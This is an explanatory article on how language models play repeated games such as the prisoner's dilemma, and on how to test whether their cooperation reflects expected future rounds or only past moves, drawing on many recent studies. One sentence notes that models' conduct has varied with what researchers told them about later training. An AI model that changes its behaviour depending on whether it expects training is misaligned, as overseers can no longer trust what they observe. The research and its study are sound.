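# Whether AI systems act on expected future interactions or only on past ones

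## Repeated games and how language models play them

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each can see what the others did before. Economists and biologists use these games to study cooperation between parties who could each gain in the short term by letting the other down. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models play them. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play short games against one another, against human-like strategies and against people.

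A model that cooperates in a repeated game may be responding to its partner's earlier cooperation or protecting gains it expects from later rounds. Its moves can look identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires a little game theory, mostly about one game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. They then receive points:

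| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter: T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's" payoff (0). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in his computer tournaments around 1980, and many experiments on language models use them too.

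Suppose the players meet only once. Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. But the partner can reason the same way, and then both earn 1 when they could have earned 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

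Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. For repeated play, game theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S (here, 6 > 5), since otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

### Playing it again

When players meet repeatedly, the game they play each round is called the *stage game*, and the record of past moves that a player can see is called the *history*. A player who defects may now do worse in later rounds, because the partner can respond. How much worse depends on how many rounds remain.

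Researchers usually model an open-ended relationship as a game that ends at random. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the *continuation probability*, and otherwise stops. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), or 10 at δ = 0.9 and 4 at δ = 0.75. (Some papers give the stopping probability, 1−δ, so a game that "ends with probability 0.1" has δ = 0.9.) The influence of expected later rounds on a current choice is called the *shadow of the future*. Human players tend to cooperate more when δ is higher.

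A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every history. Several well-known ones need only the last round:

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
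| Win-stay lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Forgiver | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

Tit for tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. It needs to remember only one round, because once it starts defecting, the previous round always includes its own defection, which triggers another. Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

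Every rule in the table refers only to the past. Whether a player benefits from cooperating with a partner who follows one of these rules depends on δ.

### When cooperation pays

Take a partner who plays grim trigger, and suppose that both sides have cooperated so far. A player who goes on cooperating gets R now, R again with probability δ, and so on:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

A player who defects gets T now. From then on the partner defects for good, the best reply to that is to defect as well, and each later round is worth P:

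T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

and multiplying through by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

Putting the defection off changes nothing, because after one more cooperative round the player faces exactly the same comparison.

At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 3/0.1 = 30 points and defection 5 + 9 = 14. Each total is the present round's payoff plus the *continuation value*, the total a player can expect from later rounds given what it does now. Defecting gains 2 points at once but cuts the continuation value from 27 to 9. At δ = 0.25, defecting still gains 2 points at once but cuts the continuation value only from 1 to about 0.3, so cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3. The better move differs between the two examples even though both have the same history of unbroken cooperation.

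A tit-for-tat partner deters less, because it takes a defector back. The player can defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then carry on as before. Only two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so the comparison is R + δR against T + δS, and cooperation pays when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = (5−3)/(3−0) = 2/3.

When δ is between 0.5 and 2/3, the right move therefore depends on the partner. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation earns 7.5 points. Defecting against a grim-trigger partner earns 6.5, while defecting once against tit for tat and then returning to cooperation earns 7.7.

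Win-stay lose-shift does worse still at these payoffs. It returns to cooperation after every mutual defection, so a player who defects every round gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. Over each pair of rounds, defecting yields 5 + δ and cooperating yields 3 + 3δ, so defecting yields more for every δ below 1.

According to the folk theorem, if players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every δ, so a high chance of meeting again makes cooperation possible but does not require it. A model that defects at δ = 0.9 has therefore not necessarily miscalculated, because it may predict that its partner will defect too.

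Experimenters use thresholds like these to design their games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates the minimum continuation probability for each of five games, then sets the actual probability above that minimum. In the battle of the sexes, a coordination game, the minimum is zero because the cooperative outcome is already an equilibrium of a single round. Cooperation in that game therefore can't show whether the prospect of future rounds affects how the models play.

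### When the last round is known

Now suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round 10, no later round remains in which either could punish or reward the other, so the single-round argument applies and both defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then will change round 10, they gain nothing by cooperating and defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to round 8, round 7 and so on back to the first round, so both players defect throughout the game.

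The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a two-step version of the game from David Hume. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helps today, the farmer will have no selfish reason to return the favour tomorrow. The neighbour expects this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvest.

Defecting in round 10 is best whatever the partner does, but defecting in round 1 is best only if the player expects the partner to reason backward too, all the way from the last round to the first. Against a tit-for-tat partner, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32. So *last-round defection*, which means cooperating until a known final round and then defecting, can be excellent play even when cooperation doesn't unravel earlier. Human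 players often do something similar, cooperating early and defecting towards the end.

Backward induction starts from the last possible round, so a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for it to work. If another round might always follow, it has no starting point.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays a repeated game through text. A program sends it a prompt with the rules and the situation, reads the move from its reply, calculates the points and writes the next prompt.

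*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) includes its full prompt. The prompt describes an interaction "over several rounds" with another agent, in which each side chooses L or R. It lists the points for each combination of choices and defines the final reward as the total over all rounds. It then gives both sides' choices and earnings from the previous round. The model must answer with a single character, L or R, and no explanation. L is cooperation, though the prompt never uses that word.

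The model carries nothing over from one query to the next. Chat products resend the earlier text with each new message, but researchers running an experiment through a programming interface have to do this themselves. A model's "memory" in a paper is therefore usually the history included in the prompt. That history may cover the last round, the last two, or every round so far, and it may describe rounds that were never played.

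In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues inferred each model's strategy from single moves rather than from full games. They asked each model fifty times for its opening move, and fifty times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. GPT-4o matched grim trigger and Claude Sonnet 4 matched Forgiver, both without exception. Llama 3.3 70B responded like a generous tit for tat, cooperating in 13 of 50 cases after its partner had exploited it. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded like a noisy win-stay lose-shift. GPT-5 was between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, cooperating in 27 of 50 cases after it had exploited its partner. (All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.) These results show how the models respond to one past round. Because the prompt described the future in the same vague words every time, they can't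 show whether a different future would have changed the answers.

To test this, researchers vary the *horizon*, which is what a player is told or believes about how many rounds remain. In other experiments, Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with the probability that the interaction ends after each round, or with a statement that it lasts ten rounds or at least ten. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used some games with a stated continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 and others with a stated length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds, which are the expected lengths at those probabilities, respectively.

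The horizon in the prompt may differ from the real one. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the model Gemma 3 12B play thirty rounds in every game without telling them the number of rounds. A model's choice should be judged by the horizon in its prompt, because the model has no access to the program's stopping rule.

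Mistaking a game of unknown length for one with a known upper limit can reverse the prediction. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described its games as having a hidden length but a known upper limit, where backward induction leads to defection from the start. But the prompts showed the current round number and nothing about the length. The models cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through the fifteenth and last round. The corrected paper no longer treats this as a departure from theory, since players who think the game may well continue can cooperate in equilibrium.

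Wording can matter as much as payoffs, so many prompts avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls the moves Blue and Yellow. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of renaming the moves. With the usual labels, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% whatever the payoffs or framing. With the moves renamed Circle and Square, all four models tested shifted to noisy, mixed play. The wording of the goal can matter just as much. When Pal and colleagues added the line "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already made total points the reward, Claude Sonnet 4 went from cooperating in all fifty opening moves to cooperating in none, while GPT-5 still cooperated in all fifty.

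The model's training also matters. A *base* model has only been trained to predict text. *Post-training* then shapes it into an assistant, first with demonstrations of good answers and often afterwards with human preferences or rewards. Most experiments use post-trained models, since those are the ones people talk to. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the stages directly in seven families of openly available models, testing a base version, a version trained on demonstrations and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Each version played 200 rounds with copies of itself (*self-play*). The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. Self-play makes versions harder to compare, because changing the model also changes its partner and therefore the history both players respond to. So *Coopshift* also included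 separate tests in which every version saw the same past record.

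## Reacting to the past and anticipating the future: the distinction

One expression describes a player's behaviour in any repeated game:

p(a | h, f)

This is the probability that the player makes move a, given the history h and the *expected future* f. The expected future includes how likely the player thinks further rounds are and how it expects the partner to respond in them to the present move. The expression gives a probability because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

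Let p(a | h, f) be the probability that a player makes move a, given the history h and the expected future f. A player is *reactive* if changing f alone never changes this probability, so that p(a | h, f) = p(a | h, f′) for all a, h, f and f′. A player is *anticipatory* if changing f alone changes the probability in at least one case.

An anticipatory player usually reacts as well. For example, it may cooperate at δ = 0.9 and defect at δ = 0.25, but still punish a defector at δ = 0.9. A player that always defects counts as reactive, even though it doesn't react to anything. A player can also anticipate badly. A model that started defecting because another round had become more likely would be anticipatory, but it would probably be doing the opposite of what its incentives favor.

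Ordinary play rarely changes f while h stays the same. For example, Liu and colleagues compared single decisions with 200-round games, but their single-decision prompts left out both the past record and any statement about later rounds, so either omission could explain a difference in choices. In other tests, they kept the past record fixed and varied whether the instructions described a final round or possible further interaction. The post-trained models' choices depended on which description the prompt contained, which is anticipatory behaviour by the definition above.

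### Why every strategy is a function of history

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every history, so it might seem that every player must be reactive. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, call such a rule a "behavioural intention" but deny that it reflects a genuine intention in the model.

But a strategy is a plan for one game, in which δ or the number of rounds is fixed. The player's only evidence about its partner is what the partner has done so far. The history therefore determines what the player expects, and f can be left out of the formula unless the game changes.

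Suppose one player plays grim trigger whatever δ is, and a second plays grim trigger when δ is at least 0.5 but always defects when it is lower. At δ = 0.9 they make the same move after every history, so an observer could not tell them apart from any number of games at that setting. At δ = 0.25, the first opens with cooperation and the second with defection.

Last-round defection is also a function of history, because the number of rounds already played determines which round comes next. A player who defects in round 10 of a ten-round game, after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, might well cooperate in round 10 of a twenty-round game after the same nine rounds.

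This is a problem for studies that infer strategies from play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, compared 20,000 records of ten-round play with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. Suppose a player and its partner cooperate for nine rounds, then the player defects in the announced last round. Its record matches none of the four rules, but differs from three of them only in the last round. Han and colleagues acknowledge that end-game reasoning could cause departures like this, but their method can only count them as deviations from a rule.

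### Tit for tat

Tit for tat is reactive because it copies its partner's previous move at δ = 0.9, at δ = 0.25 and in an announced last round.

Yet a player who looks ahead can have good reason to adopt tit for tat. Suppose the player has to pick a rule before the game and leave it to run against a tit-for-tat partner. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, no rule earns more than tit for tat. At δ = 0.25, always defecting earns more. The player's choice of rule is anticipatory because it depends on δ, but tit for tat is still reactive once it is running.

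Reacting to the past and anticipating the future can lead to different choices after a mistake. Suppose both sides are playing tit for tat at δ = 0.9 and the partner defects once by accident. The player retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation a round later, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other. From the retaliation onward, the player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1−0.9²), or about 26 points. If the player forgives the defection instead, the partner copies its cooperation and both return to 3 points a round, worth 30. A player who knew its partner's rule and worked out the consequences at that moment would therefore forgive. Retaliation can still make sense for a player who is unsure of the partner, but it is poor evidence of foresight on its own.

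### Foresight at the moment of choice and foresight in training

A reactive rule can thus be a product of foresight. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of three language models write a strategy in plain language and then translate it into program code, which the researchers ran against opponents' histories. Such code may only look up past moves. Any anticipation would have happened when the model wrote the strategy, and the way to test for it is to change the future described in the writing prompt.

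Training can similarly select a rule that nobody wrote down. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners far simpler than a language model. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. For instance, a news recommender that tries to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Designers may hope that a system that learns only from immediate results will have no incentive to change its users.

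To test that hope, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depended on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. Always cooperating yields 0 per step, and always defecting yields −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to optimize only the current step's reward, so it should have defected. Its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. It had no information about its earlier or later moves, so neither could affect what it did.

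With ordinary training, the learner defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies taken from the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, particularly in large populations with short intervals. A learner that had been cooperating was collecting the benefits of its own earlier moves, so it scored well and the procedure copied it. Although each learner still updated itself on immediate reward alone, the later consequences of its moves now affected whether it was copied.

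A control experiment supported this explanation. Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that maximised the total reward over the last few steps, and cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one step.

They also found cooperation without an outer loop, even though nothing in this set-up took later rewards into account. In three of five runs, a learner using *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each move, went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. If its previous moves had been an even mix, defecting would have earned an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner mostly repeated its previous move, so it tended to defect after defecting and cooperate after cooperating, which made cooperating look better than it was.

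As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most settings, but it did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

A language model's cooperation could have a similar origin. If training rewarded models for answering cooperation with cooperation, the trained model might do so without estimating anything about later rounds. The definition applies to the trained model as it stands: change only the expected future, and see whether the move changes. If it does, the model is using information about the future when it chooses. If it doesn't, any foresight came from training or from whoever wrote the rule. (Training could also have tied particular moves to phrases such as "final round", which would pass the test without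 any working out.)

### Forecasting one move, and cooperating for its own sake

A player can predict its partner's next move and still ignore every later round. Two friends trying to meet at a café without talking beforehand will each go where they expect the other to go, even if they expect never to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a prediction makes no difference to a player who considers only the current round, because defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. Planning also requires the player to predict how its current move will affect the partner's later moves.

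A player may also cooperate because it values cooperation in itself, or because its training made cooperation a default. Single-round games can show this, since there are no later rounds for cooperation to affect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a single-round public goods game. Each player either keeps some points or puts them into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. GPT-4o often contributed, but did so much less often when prompted to reason step by step first.

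Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) got the same result in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with eight of their nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-4o was again the exception, sometimes cooperating and sometimes defecting. If the other eight cooperate when the same game repeats, a general preference for cooperation is an unlikely explanation, though they could still be reacting to the partner's past moves.

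A cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a model acts on expected future interactions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates show differences between models, whereas anticipation is a difference in one model's moves under different expected futures. A model with a high or low cooperation rate might or might not show that difference.

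### Repeating one's own moves

A model that has cooperated for eight rounds may cooperate in the ninth largely because it cooperated in the eighth. Han and colleagues measured this tendency in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each played by two copies of the same model. The prompts gave the number of rounds, presented the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise, and told the player that it was cooperative or selfish.

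For each model, Han and colleagues estimated how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Write p(CD) for the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and its partner defected, and so on for the other three. Two contrasts then separate the influence of the player's own last move from that of its partner's:

persistence = ½[p(CC) + p(CD)] − ½[p(DC) + p(DD)]

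reciprocity = ½[p(CC) + p(DC)] − ½[p(CD) + p(DD)]

Persistence is the extra cooperation that follows the player's own cooperation, and reciprocity is the extra cooperation that follows the partner's. Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. The five models looked quite different:

| Model | Persistence | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.28 | 0.14 |
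| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | −0.10 |

In every model, the player's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did, though only narrowly for Claude. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models were their developers' small models, and Grok ran without reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

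The persistence figures probably overstate how much the models repeat themselves, because they pool games with different personality lines. Qwen cooperated in about 80% of its decisions when its prompt described it as selfish and in only 7% when its prompt described it as cooperative. (Han and colleagues suspect that the interrogation story doesn't make clear whom to cooperate with.) Qwen's last move therefore indicates which line was in its prompt. If Qwen had picked every move at random at those two rates, regardless of earlier moves, the pooled games would still have shown a persistence of about 0.54.

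Persistence can also come from a punishment rule. Grim trigger scores 0.5 on both contrasts because it keeps defecting after its own defections. GPT-4, an older model, played much like this in experiments by Akata and colleagues, where it kept defecting after its partner defected once. Han and colleagues present their contrasts as descriptions of play and draw no conclusion about causes.

A long run of cooperation is not enough to show that a player is protecting its later gains, because simply repeating its previous move would produce the same run. Persistence and reciprocity both describe how p(a | h, f) varies with the history h. Every game in the experiment had ten announced rounds, so the contrasts can't show whether a different horizon would have changed the moves.

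### Cooperating with a copy

Two copies of a model that face the same prompt will often make the same choice. A player who knows this might reason, even if there are no later rounds, that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too, and that both will then do better than if both defect. Philosophers disagree about this argument. It holds under *evidential decision theory*, because the player's choice is evidence of what the partner will choose, but not under *causal decision theory*, because the player's choice does not cause the partner's.

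*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) examined whether models favour their own copies simply because they are copies. It analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. According to Kundu and colleagues, the models learned whether their partner would reach the same conclusion as they did. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a matching copy. Their apparent response to meeting themselves was a response to the expected match.

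Kundu and colleagues told each model that its partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma was similar to it, by an amount that ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on the grounds that defecting is better whatever the partner does.

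The models could cooperate with little evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes did so when told that a similarity score was unavailable.

In one of its written explanations, Gemini put the threshold for s at (T−R)/(T−P), which is also the threshold for δ against a grim-trigger partner. A high chance that the partner will match one's choice can thus support cooperation in a single round, much as a high chance of meeting again can in a repeated game. In self-play experiments, the partner is a copy of the model. A model that treats this as likely might cooperate because it expects a match, and its behavior could be mistaken for a response to expected later rounds. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner cooperated for a related reason, since its present move was correlated with the earlier move that set its reward. A model that cooperates only because it expects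 a match should cooperate as readily in an announced last round as in any other.

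## What evidence would show that a model anticipates

Liu and colleagues had copies of SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, play a 200-round public goods game. The base version contributed to the common pool in nearly every decision. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, so a player protecting its later gains might have done the same. But the model contributed just as often when it got less back. Its contribution rate was 99.8% when each contributed point returned 0.8 points to the contributor, and 99.9% when each returned only 0.4. The model also chose the cooperative move over 99% of the time in three quite different games. A fixed preference for one of the options would explain all of these results.

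A low rate of cooperation is just as ambiguous, because a player that looks ahead may defect when it expects its partner to defect. Even a change in the rate during a game can have more than one cause. People often stop cooperating towards the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) gives two possible reasons. Some players may have cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Others may be willing to cooperate whenever their partner does, but stop because they expect the partner to stop.

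### Changing only the future

To test for anticipation, an experimenter can hold the history fixed and change only the stated future. The experimenter writes a record of past rounds and puts it into two prompts with the same rules, payoffs and round number. One prompt announces the last round, and the other announces that another round will probably follow. The model makes a single move in reply to each prompt, many times over, and the result is the difference between two cooperation rates:

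Δ = p(cooperate | h, another round likely) − p(cooperate | h, last round)

For a purely reactive model, Δ is zero for every history h, but the measured value will still vary by chance. If a model cooperates half the time and answers each prompt 100 times, gaps of up to about 14 percentage points are consistent with chance.

This design works better with language models than with people, because a researcher can give a model an invented record of forty rounds and ask it the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation.

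Many experiments instead run whole games at several horizons. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) ran a repeated trust game at continuation probabilities from 0.70 to 0.95, which give 3.3 to 20 expected rounds. For most models, the average score per round peaked at around 13 expected rounds, where cooperation was also near its maximum. Even longer games helped some models and hurt others.

This is hard to interpret, because every game produces its own history and a long game leaves more time for things to go wrong. Imagine two grim-trigger players who ignore the future entirely. In each round there is a 5% chance that one of them defects by mistake, which ends cooperation for good. In a 3-round game they would both cooperate in about 90% of rounds, and in a 20-round game in about 61%. The horizon would seem to matter even though neither player's rule refers to it. (Opening moves escape this problem,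 since every game starts with the same empty history.)

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* describes matched games of finite length as the cleanest way to isolate the incentives that come from continuation. Its own open-ended games begin with 200 guaranteed rounds, after which each further round has a 75% chance of happening. A player who knows this has far more to lose in round 50 than a 75% chance of continuing suggests. Even in matched games, the histories can differ after the first round, which a fixed record prevents.

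Researchers can make the same kind of comparison outside games, where models' conduct has also varied with what researchers told them about later training.

### Four increasingly demanding findings

How much a difference between the two prompts proves depends on what else the experimenter can show about it. In order of difficulty, the findings are that:

1. the move changes;
2. it changes in the direction that incentives predict;
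3. it changes near the predicted threshold;
4. the effect survives new wording and unfamiliar games.

Any reliable change in the move rules out both a purely reactive rule, such as tit for tat, and mere repetition of the model's own past moves, but it doesn't show why the move changed. Language models often respond to small differences in wording, so a useful control is to change a sentence that doesn't affect the incentives and see how much the move shifts.

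Whether a longer expected future should make a player more cooperative depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a cooperative partner has more reason to cooperate when another round is likely. In one assurance game, three players each choose between joining a project and keeping a safe 3 points. Those who join earn 3.6 if at least two players join, and nothing otherwise. A player who expects the others to join should join too, even in the last round, so the number of rounds left should make little difference. A model that became more cooperative at any mention of a future would look strategic in the first game but not in the second. Past play matters too, because a longer future gives little reason to start cooperating with a partner that has defected forty times in a row.

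Finding a threshold requires testing several continuation probabilities. The experimenter also has to tell the model what rule its partner follows, because with Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is 0.5 against grim trigger and 2/3 against tit for tat. A threshold of 0.5 is hard to test because a model that merely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely" would switch there too. A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether the switching point moves. Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 lowers the grim-trigger threshold from 0.5 to 1/3. At a continuation probability of 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 5 points in both versions, while defecting is worth about 5.7 in the first and 4.7 in the second. A model that weighs later payoffs should therefore defect in the first version and cooperate in the second. If it also values cooperation itself, it may switch at a lower probability than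 the formula gives, but the switching point should still move with the payoffs.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* shows that wording can greatly change one model's behavior and barely affect another's. In one of its games, each player privately receives a number, claims to hold one at least that high, and can challenge the other's claim. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on about 8% of its low numbers when the description told a story about claims and challenges, and on 65–67% when it was a formal account or a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 58–59% under all three. The descriptions were not perfectly equivalent, as only the story used the word "bluff". This comparison did not involve the horizon, but a horizon effect found under a single description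 could depend on wording in the same way, even if another model behaves similarly under every description.

### The same record with and without a future

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a fixed-history test on 21 small models, each with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were the base, demonstration-trained and further-trained versions of seven open lineages.

Each prompt placed the model in round 41 of one of seven games, with either no past record or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven scripted histories. In some histories everyone had cooperated or nobody had, in others only the model or only its partners had, and in a few the players alternated or changed their behaviour after twenty rounds. This made 22 conditions, and each model answered each prompt 20 times. In one set of prompts, the researchers told the model that the interaction ended after the current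 round. In the other, they told it that there was a 99% chance of another round, that its action would be visible in future rounds, and that its goal was to maximise its long-run points.

The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over the seven lineages, and changes in percentage points. For the traveler's dilemma, it gives the average claim, scaled from 0 (lowest allowed) to 100 (highest allowed).

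| Game | Final round | 99% chance of another | Change | Change, base | Change, demonstrations | Change, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Assurance | 72.9 | 75.1 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
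| Trust | 73.9 | 75.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma (claims) | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

The clearest rise in cooperation is in the shared-resource game, where three players each take either one unit or a larger amount, and every unit is worth less the more they take in total. At one of the payoff settings, each player earns 3.5 points if all take one unit and 3 if all take more, but a player who takes more while the others take one unit earns 4.5. Taking more is better in any single round, so restraint can benefit a player only through the others' later moves. The models showed more restraint when later rounds were likely, as expected from the incentives. The effect was about four times as large in the fully post-trained models as in the base models, though it varied widely between lineages, with a standard deviation of 21 points around the 25-point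 average.

If the models had been weighing later payoffs, cooperation should have risen by a similar amount in the public goods game and the donation game. In the donation game, each player can pay a cost to give a benefit to the other two. In both games, as in the shared-resource game, cooperating is costly in a single round, but everyone gains if everyone does it. If the other players follow grim trigger, a continuation probability of 0.94 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in all three games, at every payoff setting tested. The models were told that the chance of continuing was 99%, yet their cooperation changed by 15 points in the shared-resource game and by 3 or less in the other two.

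One possible explanation is that models associate shared resources with overfishing and conservation. The pool in this game did not shrink from round to round, so taking too much did no lasting damage, but a model might have taken less as if it did. The averages may also understate what the models can do, because they include histories in which the partners had never cooperated, where a longer future gave little reason to start. But that applies to all the games, so it doesn't easily explain why they differ.

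The near-zero average for public goods also combines changes in opposite directions at the two post-trained stages. The models still contributed about 74% of the time in a round they had been told was the last, so the prospect of further rounds did not produce most of those contributions.

### A response in an unexpected direction

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. If the claims are equal, both players receive what they claimed. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with a bonus added for the player who made it and the same amount subtracted for the other. At one setting, claims run from 2 to 9 and the bonus is 1.7. If both players claim 9, they earn 9 points each, but a player who claims 8 against 9 earns 9.7 and the other earns 6.3. Undercutting an equal claim by one always gains 0.7 points, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to claim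 2.

Repetition gives players a reason to keep their claims high, because undercutting now may lead the partner to claim less later. Claims should therefore be at least as high when another round is likely as when the game is about to end. In the test, claims were about 13 points lower when another round was likely, and the average fell at all three stages of training.

Two players who always claim the minimum are in equilibrium however long the game lasts, so low claims aren't necessarily a mistake. But this doesn't explain why the prospect of more rounds would lower the claims. The models meet the definition of anticipatory behaviour because their moves changed with the stated future, but they don't meet the harder requirement that the change should follow the incentives.

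The prompts offer one possible reason. Only the 99% version set the goal of maximising long-run points, and a model with a points goal in front of it may be quicker to undercut. A similar line in Pal and colleagues' prompt was enough to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from cooperating in its opening moves. The 99% version also mentioned that later players would see the model's action. Liu and colleagues present their result as the combined effect of all these instructions, so the horizon's own share is unknown. A cleaner pair of prompts would keep the goal and the visibility the same, and change a single number in a sentence such as "the game continues with probability 99%". (Using several numbers would also allow a search for a threshold, which is impossible with only 0% and 99%.)

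### Past records in a declared last round

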